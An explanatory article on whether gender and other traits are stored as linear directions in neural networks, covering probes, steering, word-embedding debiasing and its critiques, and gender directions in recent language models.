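# Are gender, other demographic traits and personality represented as directions inside neural networks?

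## What does it mean for a trait to be a direction in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of arithmetic steps, called layers. The network learns the details of these steps in training, and a person can't tell what the intermediate lists represent by looking at them. In 2013, researchers studying language models that gave every word one fixed list of numbers found that subtracting the list for "king" from the list for "queen" gave about the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". This led to the idea that networks store recognisable properties of their input, such as a person's gender, age or personality, as directions in a space of numbers. If that is right, a little linear algebra is enough to read, change or remove a trait.

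Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that researchers mean different things by the term, which matters to anyone who hopes to remove a bias by subtracting a direction.

### From words to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The vector a network computes at a given layer for a given piece of input is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

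*It's How You Ask* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for gender-associated language bias. The model has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 280 activations, or 860,160 numbers.

Because the layers mix in context, the word "nurse" gets a different activation after a sentence about a man than after a sentence about a woman. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes early layers as holding more grammar and local meaning, and later ones more abstract content. Researchers therefore have to choose which layer and tokens to use, and a result from one choice may not hold for another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token of a text at a layer a little under halfway through the model. *It's How You Ask* averaged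 over all the tokens. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), which studied Google's older model BERT, averaged over the pieces of a single word.

A network stores gender as a direction when it spreads gender over many of the 3,072 numbers in fixed proportions, so that one weighted sum recovers it. This is only slightly more complicated than the simplest method, which would be to reserve one of the numbers for gender.

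### Reading, removing and adding a direction

Take a toy activation with only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A direction is a vector of length 1, and u qualifies because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The projection of h on u is their dot product, which says how far h lies along u:

h · u = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

If u is a gender direction with "female" at the positive end, 2.6 is this activation's gender score. The part of h that lies along u is 2.6 × u = (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it leaves

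h − (h · u)u = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The projection of this remainder on u is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. Both numbers changed, and neither one alone represented gender.

Neutralising means doing this to every activation, so that the projection no longer differs between groups. The projection can be set to any value c, not only zero, with the formula h − (h · u)u + cu. The choice of c can matter. If activations for women average 7 on the direction and those for men average 5, then 6 lies between the groups, while 0 is far outside the model's normal range.

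Steering is a simpler operation that adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, giving h + αu. With α = 2, the toy activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Adding the same multiple to every activation leaves the gap between women and men unchanged, whereas neutralising closes it.

All this assumes that we already know u. One common way to find it is to take the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts about women minus the average for texts about men.

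d = μ(women) − μ(men),  u = d / length of d

Another is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation and an offset b. In its most common form, logistic regression, the prediction is

P(woman | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and the weight vector w, scaled to length 1, can serve as a direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* did this for BERT. It trained a linear classifier on word forms with unambiguous gender, took the weights as the model's gender direction and used the projection of any other word as that word's gender score. Probes do not always find much. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe that had to tell whether a woman's or a man's name stood at the end of a message reached an accuracy of only 0.717 at its best layer, while a probe for the gender-associated style of the wording reached 0.988.

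The mean difference and the probe's weights generally point in different directions. Suppose a network stores gender along (1, 0) and occupation along (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, so a change in occupation also shifts the first coordinate. To read gender alone, a probe needs weights that ignore occupation, such as (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the gender vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the occupation vector. The vector that reads gender therefore differs from the vector that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the same geometry with the features "cat" and "happy".

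Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the more general point, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of 3,072 numbers. If the first number of every activation became ten times larger, the first entry of a steering vector would have to grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the first weight of a probe would have to shrink tenfold to give the same score. The difference also matters in practice, since Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detects the concept is not the one that best changes it.

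### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reference for the general idea is Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Informally, the hypothesis is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park and colleagues pointed out that people had meant at least three things by this, and their main example was male versus female:

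- The differences between matched words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") all lie along one line.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved that these are connected, at least at the very end of the model. Write λ for the final activation and γ(y) for the vector of a possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to e^(λ · γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

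log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

So if the differences for all such word pairs are parallel, we can read the gender of the next word from the activation along a single direction, up to a scale that varies from pair to pair.

Park and colleagues tested whether the differences are parallel for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. The concepts included male versus female, verb forms, countries and capitals, and translation between languages. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along it. Matched pairs aligned much better than random ones for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part. They also steered the model by adding the male-to-female vector. Without it, the most likely word after "Long live the" was "king". At a strength of 0.2 it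 was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. In a similar test, the same vector did not affect the choice between "King" and "king", as expected if it represents only gender.

A model's outputs don't determine the angles between its concepts. If we stretch and skew all the word vectors and apply the compensating change to the activations, the next-word probabilities stay exactly the same, but the angles change. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product used in the worked example, and what it means to "remove the part along u" depends on which product we choose. Park and colleagues chose a different product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular, and they found that most of their concepts roughly were. Lee and colleagues note a later objection that this evidence is weak because even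 random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The theory also covers only the last layer, while most experiments with traits use middle layers. Lee and colleagues say that linear structure tends to show up most clearly in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* features as directions, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and some networks represent a token's position in concentric shells. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that networks represent *some* features as directions. Lee and colleagues sensibly argue that a claim worth testing must specify one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts.

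Whether a linear probe can find a feature can depend on how researchers define it. One example is a small language model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were 62–75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" relative to the player to move. Gender has the same problem, because one study may test whether a vector turns "king" into "queen" and another whether a model expects a nurse to be a woman.

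### What else a trait could look like

A trait can be stored linearly and still need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues give the example of weekdays, which form a circle in a flat plane, so it takes two directions to capture them. Traits with several unordered values also need more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a corner for each value. Three nationalities would form a triangle, and no single direction would put them in a meaningful order.

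If a trait is represented along a curve, removing one direction can leave some information about the trait behind. Suppose that age runs along an arc, with children at one end, pensioners at the other and middle-aged people at the top. A probe trained to tell children from pensioners finds a direction that separates them well. Removing that direction flattens the arc onto a line where children and pensioners coincide, but both are still easy to tell from middle-aged people.

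Separate features for separate contexts may be the most troublesome case for anyone trying to remove a bias. Imagine a model that records gender on its first number when the text gives a pronoun, and on its second when the text gives a name:

| Person in the text | Activation | After neutralising the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, pronoun | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Man, pronoun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
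| Woman, name | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Man, name | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The difference between the women's mean and the men's mean, computed over all four cases, lies along (0.71, 0.71). Neutralising this direction leaves the women as a group at the same two points as the men, so a probe trained on all the sentences together does no better than chance. But a probe trained only on the sentences with pronouns still classifies every one correctly.

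### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model represents gender as a direction" can stand for any of four claims.

- A classifier can predict gender from the activations. This takes a probe that succeeds on texts it did not see in training, and that beats a classifier working from the obvious cues in the input.
- The model uses that information. Here somebody has to intervene, for example by replacing the gender part of an activation with the value from a matched text about the other gender. The output should change as it would if the text itself had changed, and equally large changes in random directions should do much less.
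- One direction changes the behaviour. Steering along it should shift the output by more as the push grows, again by more than random directions do, and without wrecking unrelated outputs.
- That direction holds all the information. The test is to neutralise it and then train fresh probes, nonlinear ones and context-specific ones included. They should all fall to chance.

The last two are easy to confuse. In the imaginary model above, steering along the average direction pushes towards "woman" both in sentences with pronouns and in sentences with names, so it would look like the only gender direction. But removing it leaves gender in both kinds of sentence. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary text, because later layers may respond to a push that ordinary text would never give them.

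Even high probe accuracy shows only that a trait can be predicted from the activations. The trait is often plain in the input, and if the text contains the word "mother", it would be strange if the activations carried no trace of it. Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that activations cannot contain more information about a trait than the text did. Garg found that a classifier given only the words predicted the age, gender and other attributes of a chatbot's users about as well as published probes did.

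The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the trait. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that could succeed by recognising individual words, since most words belong mainly to one category. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise in activations that hold no information about the property. Keeping the probe linear only partly solves this. With 3,072 numbers per activation and only a thousand examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so only its accuracy on held-out examples counts.

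Even when part of a network represents a trait, the rest may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In 73.9% of them, 37 times the chance rate, a linear probe could still recover the right answer from the last layer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) more directly measured the gap between what a probe relies on and what the model uses, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split a probe for true and false statements into many small features and switched off groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random ones flipped 1%. The study tested one probe for truth in one model, so the percentages are weak evidence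 about gender. The method would also work for gender, and it shows how much of what a probe relies on can have little effect on the model's outputs.

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and swapped activations from one image into the processing of another. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count from some last-layer activations, but swapping those had no effect on the answer.

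### Two kinds of template

If someone has found a gender direction and wants to neutralise it, it matters what the corrected system starts from. The word "template" can mean two things here.

Developers can use a trained model as a template for another, for instance by training it further on medical records or by having a smaller model imitate its answers. If they neutralise gender in the template, the new model may be neutral too, or its own training may rebuild the gender difference from any traces the correction left.

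A template can also be a default representation, the activation that a model produces for a person whose gender the text leaves open, such as "the engineer" with no name or pronoun. This default may not be gender-neutral. Suppose women average 2 on the gender direction, men average −2, and engineers of unstated gender average −1.5. Setting every projection to −1.5 makes the groups identical on that direction, but it shifts the women's average by 3.5 and the men's by only 0.5.

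## Is gender a direction in word embeddings, and does neutralising it remove the bias?

Researchers first described gender as a direction in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language models of the early 2010s used to represent words. Training brings two words close together if they often appear near each other or tend to appear near the same other words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which end up close because both appear in similar sentences about cities.

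Models that compute a new activation for every context have since replaced word embeddings for most uses. The experiments below are therefore dated, but they are still the easiest way to see what neutralising gender does and what it leaves behind, because word embeddings have no layers or prompts to account for.

### Finding the direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, which the word2vec method had learned from Google News articles. They kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two words' vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

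Bolukbasi and colleagues first projected occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. American crowd workers rated the same occupations for gender stereotypes, and their ratings correlated with the projections at 0.51. Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for words x and y that complete the analogy "she is to x as he is to y". They scored each pair by cos(she − he, x − y) and considered only pairs whose vectors were at most 1 apart, so that x and y would be related in meaning. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the top 150 pairs, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and at least half judged 72 to be appropriate, such as queen–king.

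A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because words have other uses: "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. So Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, three of pronouns (such as she–he), one of first names (Mary–John) and six of ordinary words (such as woman–man and daughter–son). In each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's, which gave ten difference vectors, d₁ to d₁₀.

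If the embedding stored gender perfectly as a direction, all ten would be parallel. They weren't, so the next step was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction that a set of vectors has most in common. The first principal component is the unit vector g that maximises

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

and its share of the variance is this sum divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the ten vectors. Ten parallel vectors would give a share of 100%. With ten perpendicular vectors of equal length, every component would get 10%. In the real data the first component explained most of the variance and stood far above the rest, whereas for random vectors the shares declined gradually.

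Other papers have found similar results. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) also settled on one direction, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026), a small preprint that used its own word pairs, reports that the first component explains about 48% of the variance and the first five explain nearly 80%. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) ran the analysis on nine of the original pairs in four recent language models, and the first component again dominated.

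A large share shows that the chosen pairs are consistent with one another. The later dispute was mostly about how much of the gender information in the other 26,000 words lies along g, which the share doesn't measure.

With g in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direct bias of an embedding as the average size of the projection on g, over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

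The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1 and 327 occupations as N, direct bias was 0.08. They took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The figure is less impressive given that randomly oriented vectors in 300 dimensions would score about 0.05, though an average hides extreme words like "receptionist".

### Neutralise and equalise

The correction has two steps. Neutralising removes the part of a word along g, as in the formula from the previous section, and then rescales what is left to length 1:

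w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

Neutralising applies only to words that are not gendered by definition, since "queen" should stay female. To identify the gendered words, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 using dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier to find similar ones. The classifier labelled 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries as gendered, and the researchers treated the rest as neutral.

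Equalising deals with gendered pairs. "Babysit" may lie closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" even after it has lost its own gender component, because the two grandparents differ in more than gender. The equalise step gives both words the same non-gender part and places them at equal distances on either side of zero. If μ is the average of the pair and ν is μ without its part along g, the new vectors are

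w′ = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

with a plus for the word on the positive side. Take invented vectors with two numbers, where the first is gender (negative for female) and the second is childcare. Grandmother is (−0.6, 0.8), grandfather is (0.8, 0.6) and the neutralised "babysit" is (0, 1). Before equalising, "babysit" has a dot product of 0.8 with grandmother and 0.6 with grandfather. The average of the pair is (0.1, 0.7), so ν = (0, 0.7), and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.71. Grandmother becomes (−0.71, 0.7) and grandfather (0.71, 0.7), and "babysit" now has a dot product of 0.7 with both. *It's All in the Name* (2019) proves that this works in general: the new vectors have length 1, and every neutral word is equally far from both members of the pair.

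The method succeeded on the analogy test, cutting the share of stereotyped pairs in the top 150 from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the corrected one completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because the embedding associates both softball and receptionists with women. They measured how much of the similarity between two words w and v comes from gender by comparing it before and after removing g:

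β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

Here w⊥ and v⊥ are the two vectors with their components along g removed. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. After the correction, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest the softball end. But "bookkeeper", one of the most female occupations in the original ranking, remained in the five.

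β also relies on g, so it can't detect any gender association that g doesn't capture. Once two words have no component along g, removing g changes nothing, and β is zero for them whatever else they have in common.

### What survives

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information that g did not capture. They examined the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released and gender-neutral GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had published in 2018. GloVe fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. Zhao and colleagues changed its training objective so that gender would collect in the last number of each vector, which users could then drop. The new objective favoured vectors in which male and female seed words differed in that number, and in which the remaining numbers of neutral words were perpendicular to the gender direction.

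Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others by their projection on he − she in the uncorrected embedding. They then ran several tests on the corrected vectors.

For clustering, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and used the k-means algorithm to divide them into two groups based only on the distances between them. For classification, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Chance accuracy is 50% in both cases. They also counted how many of each word's 100 or so nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias.

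| Test | Word2vec | After neutralising and equalising | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

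The corrections had removed little of the gender information. Gender-neutral GloVe shows the sharpest contrast between tests of the gender direction and tests that use the other directions. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) reports results from a test that offers several word pairs and checks which one best matches the difference between "he" and "she". The best match was the stereotyped pair 10.9% of the time for ordinary GloVe, 9.5% for GloVe corrected by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, and 1.4% for gender-neutral GloVe. Yet Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, which could use all the other directions, was only two points less accurate on gender-neutral GloVe than on ordinary GloVe.

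Gonen and Goldberg also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the average cosine of a word with two sets of words:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Women's names such as Amy and Lisa were still closer to words about family, and men's names such as John and Paul to words about careers. Women's names were also closer to words about the arts, and men's names to words about mathematics and science. These differences remained statistically significant in both corrected embeddings, though the difference for arts and science was only just significant in the word2vec embedding (p = 0.047).

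The clustering and classification results probably overstate the problem for ordinary words, because they come from the words most strongly associated with one gender. The most female words in the word2vec list included "mums", which is gendered by definition and should have been on the list of exceptions. They also included "breastfeeding", which no sensible correction would make independent of sex. The professions are a fairer sample, and for them the correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.606.

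How much bias survives also depends on how the neutralising is done. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, repeated the classification test after neutralising every word and skipping the equalise step. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% on word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% on GloVe. These drops are much larger than the ones Gonen and Goldberg found, but accuracy was still well above chance.

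### Why the words stay together

Three invented vectors show how this happens. The first number stands for gender, with women at the negative end, the second for domestic and caring work, and the third for technical work:

- nurse: (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1)
- receptionist: (−0.4, 0.7, 0.2)
- engineer: (0.5, 0.1, 0.8)

Neutralising sets the first number to zero, and the cosines change as follows:

| Pair | Before | After |
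|---|---|---|
| Nurse and receptionist | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nurse and engineer | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Receptionist and engineer | 0.04 | 0.39 |

All three words now have the same gender score, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are as close as before, and "engineer" is still far from both. Anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female and "engineer" male can guess which way "receptionist" leaned from the second and third numbers.

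A word's gender score only summarises a pattern that the rest of its embedding also reflects. Gonen and Goldberg likewise treat the projection on g as a measurement of how gendered a word is, not as the cause.

Neutralising has an even smaller effect in the real embedding. Removing the g component from a word whose cosine with g is 0.08, the average for occupations, reduces its squared length by less than 1%. If two such words had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, it falls to about 0.497. A correction this small can hardly change a word's nearest neighbours, except for the few words that have a large component along g.

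### Was it the wrong direction?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued, roughly, that Bolukbasi and colleagues were right to neutralise a gender direction but chose the direction badly. They started from a proof that neutralising can work.

Methods like word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table M of how strongly each word goes with each other word in the training text. An entry of the table is approximately the dot product of one word's vector with a second vector, called a context vector, that the method learns for the other word. Suppose that the fit is perfect and that context vectors are just word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. Then for any word w

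M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w · (man − woman)

If we remove w's component along man − woman, the right-hand side becomes zero, so w is equally associated with both words. The corrected vectors are the ones that training on text without the imbalance would have produced.

The proof has conditions that Bolukbasi and colleagues did not meet. They scaled all vectors to length 1 before the correction, which breaks the link with the table because a vector's length also carries information. They also removed only the first principal component, but the proof requires removing every direction that the word pairs span. If one pair differs by (1, 0.2) and another by (1, −0.2), the first component is (1, 0). Removing it leaves the second number unchanged, so a word with a large second number still leans towards "woman" when compared with one pair and towards "man" when compared with the other.

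Removing more directions has not solved the problem. Kresin and colleagues removed components one at a time from word2vec, GloVe and FastText embeddings. Direct bias was close to zero after the first removal. WEAT scores rose and fell without a clear trend, while each further removal disturbed more of the words' nearest neighbours. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) compared four debiasing methods on adjectives stereotypically used for women. All four removed the explicit association with gender, but a significant implicit association remained even with the method that reduced it most.

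Ethayarajh and colleagues give good reason not to accept WEAT as evidence here. They showed that "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" if the test uses "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female if it uses "man" and "woman". When each side has only one target word, the test's effect size is always at its maximum, however small the difference in cosines. But Gonen and Goldberg's clusters and classifiers don't depend on WEAT, so this criticism doesn't affect their main result.

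As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the dot product of an unscaled word vector with the gender direction, and argued that the choice of word pair should make little difference to it. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this claim on 320 professions with the ten original pairs, and found that only about a quarter of the professions kept the same sign with all ten. For example, "surgeon" is male if the pair is she–he and female if it is woman–man. Direct bias was no more consistent. Even making a word plural could change the result. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

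Zhang and colleagues also dispute the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are very similar, so adding their difference to "computer programmer" barely moves it, and the nearest word is usually "computer programmer" itself. The standard procedure excludes that answer and returns another nearby word. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix, and it was one reason they scored pairs by direction instead. Their 19% and 6% figures therefore don't depend on the standard procedure, but the analogy in their paper's title is weaker evidence of sexism in embeddings than it looks.

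The classifier used to list gendered words that should be left alone also made mistakes. Its list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, among strongly gendered analogies, the original procedure preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate ones but 80.0% of the biased ones. They kept the same projection but computed a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralised a word only if it lay further along this direction than along the ordinary gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

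Another possibility is that gender isn't a straight direction. Vargas and Cotterell tested this with a kernel method, which implicitly maps the vectors into a larger space where some curved patterns become straight, and runs the same analysis there. None of the kernels they tried gave a consistent improvement. On word2vec the classifier still recovered gender with 71.5% to 72.0% accuracy, against 70.2% for the linear version, and on GloVe its accuracy was still 91.4% with one kernel. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, but said another nonlinear method might do better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) later tried a different nonlinear method, as part of work on algorithms that aim to erase a trait altogether.

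*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) examines how the directions for gender, race and religion combine, because a stereotype about African American women need not be the sum of one about African Americans and one about women. Cheng, Kim and Liu looked for a single direction as close as possible to the separate subspaces for each trait. It matched a direction computed from names of specific groups better than the gender or race subspace did, although most of the similarities were close to zero. "Nonlinear" in the title refers to how the traits combine, and the results don't suggest that gender itself is curved.

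The simplest reading of these results is that the gender direction is real and roughly linear, but captures only what a handful of word pairs have in common. Computing it differently helps a little.

### Was the rest ever supposed to go?

Defenders of the original method can reply that it was only meant to remove the association with explicitly gendered words, and that Gonen and Goldberg faulted it for not doing more. Ethayarajh and colleagues come close to making this argument. Their proof covers only the word pairs used to define the direction. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be closer to "policewoman" than to "policeman" if the two pairs differ in other ways. They write that neutralising with a few pairs is not the same as "erasing all vestiges of gender", and this may explain why the clusters survive.

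The original paper only partly supports this reply. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve "meaningful non-gender-related associations" between neutral words, and they said this included associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. An embedding that no longer placed "football" near "footballer" would be of little use. But they also aimed to reduce gender associations "even among gender neutral words", and they offered the softball example as a sign of progress towards that goal, so Gonen and Goldberg's criticism is fair by that standard.

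Some gender associations are also worth keeping. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that "beard" should go with male words and "bikini" with female ones. They trained a correction that preserves gender in 446 words where it is factual and removes it from 166 professions where it is stereotypical. This helps decide which words to change, but for the stereotyped words it still targets a gender direction computed from word pairs.

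It is unclear how much of the surviving similarity is bias. Nurses and receptionists both deal with the public and often work in the same buildings, so an embedding trained on text from a society without gender stereotypes might also place the two words close together. Gonen and Goldberg's tests can't distinguish this kind of similarity from similarity that exists only because writers describe both jobs the way they describe women.

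Ethayarajh and colleagues provide some evidence of the second effect. They compared the gender association of words in the text of Wikipedia with the association in an embedding trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. The researchers attribute the increase to words that share the same contexts. The same process probably also moves "nurse" closer to other female-stereotyped jobs, and neutralising only undoes the move towards female words.

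How much this matters depends on the use. Neutralising "doctor" and then equalising "he" and "she" makes "doctor" exactly as close to one pronoun as to the other, which is enough if that is the aim. Gonen and Goldberg were more worried about a program that screens CVs and learns from past decisions to favour men. Even without the words "he" and "she", such a program can learn to mark down a few words typical of women's CVs and extend the penalty to words with similar embeddings. Neutralising leaves these neighbouring words mostly the same.

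## Do language models hold the gender of a person in a text as one direction or several?

A language model's activation for a name or job title changes with the sentence and the layer, so researchers measuring gender must either average over many sentences or choose one mention in one sentence.

These activations can also mix two kinds of gender. In "The nurse said he was tired", "he" marks the person as a man, while "nurse" makes many readers expect a woman. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call gender factual if it is part of a word's meaning, and stereotypical if people only associate it with the word. A model that relies on stereotypical gender may call every pilot "he", but if factual gender is removed too, the model may call a king "she". Stereotypical gender is easy to remove on its own only if the two kinds lie along different directions.

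### A direction that reads first names

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to four small open models. For each word in nine gendered pairs, the researchers took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and copied each one with the word's partner in its place, so that "he" and "she", for example, appeared in the same 6,000 sentences. They averaged each word's activation over these sentences and ran PCA on the pairs. They left out the pair Mary–John so that they could test the resulting direction on names.

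The first component explained 32% of the variance in Mistral-7B and 39–42% in the other three models. The first component for random word pairs in Llama-3.1-8B explained 18%. Mistral's second component explained another 22%, so its pairs were less consistent with one another.

The test used 470 first names, each placed in the same 240 Wikipedia sentences. A classifier had to predict from a name's average activation whether most Americans with that name are women. The researchers compared a classifier that saw the whole activation with classifiers that saw only one projection:

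| Model | Whole activation | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

A direction computed from pronouns and common nouns can therefore separate names by gender. This is evidence that the model does not store gender from pronouns and from names in entirely separate places.

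The comparison doesn't show that the direction holds all the gender information. In OLMo and Phi, the classifier did better with a single projection than with the full activation of thousands of numbers. The projection is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it can't contain more information than they do. The classifier must have used the full activation badly, probably because it had only about 330 names to learn from. The first column therefore underestimates the gender information in the full activation, which makes it a poor standard for judging the projection.

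The researchers asked each model whether a person with a given name was male or female, and compared the probability of "female" with the share of women among Americans with that name, after spreading the names more evenly over the scale. The correlation was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.87 for Llama. The projection onto the first component correlated with the same share at only 0.40 in Mistral and 0.65 in Llama. Mistral's answers evidently reflect far more information about the gender of names than its first component captures. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since a direct question about gender may trigger processing that an ordinary Wikipedia sentence doesn't.

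### What an occupation does to a name

The same study measured how context moves a name's activation along the direction, using prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" In these models an activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the second "Jody" can reflect the job. The study compared the two mentions for 28 occupations, with "Jody is a person" as a baseline.

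In all four models, mostly female occupations gave more female projections at the second mention, and mostly male occupations gave more male ones. The probability of the answer "female" moved the same way. Ambiguous names shifted most. In every model except OLMo, the answers for strongly masculine or feminine names changed little, whatever the job. Factual evidence from a name and stereotypical evidence from a job therefore both move the activation along one direction, which is the study's best evidence for a common gender axis.

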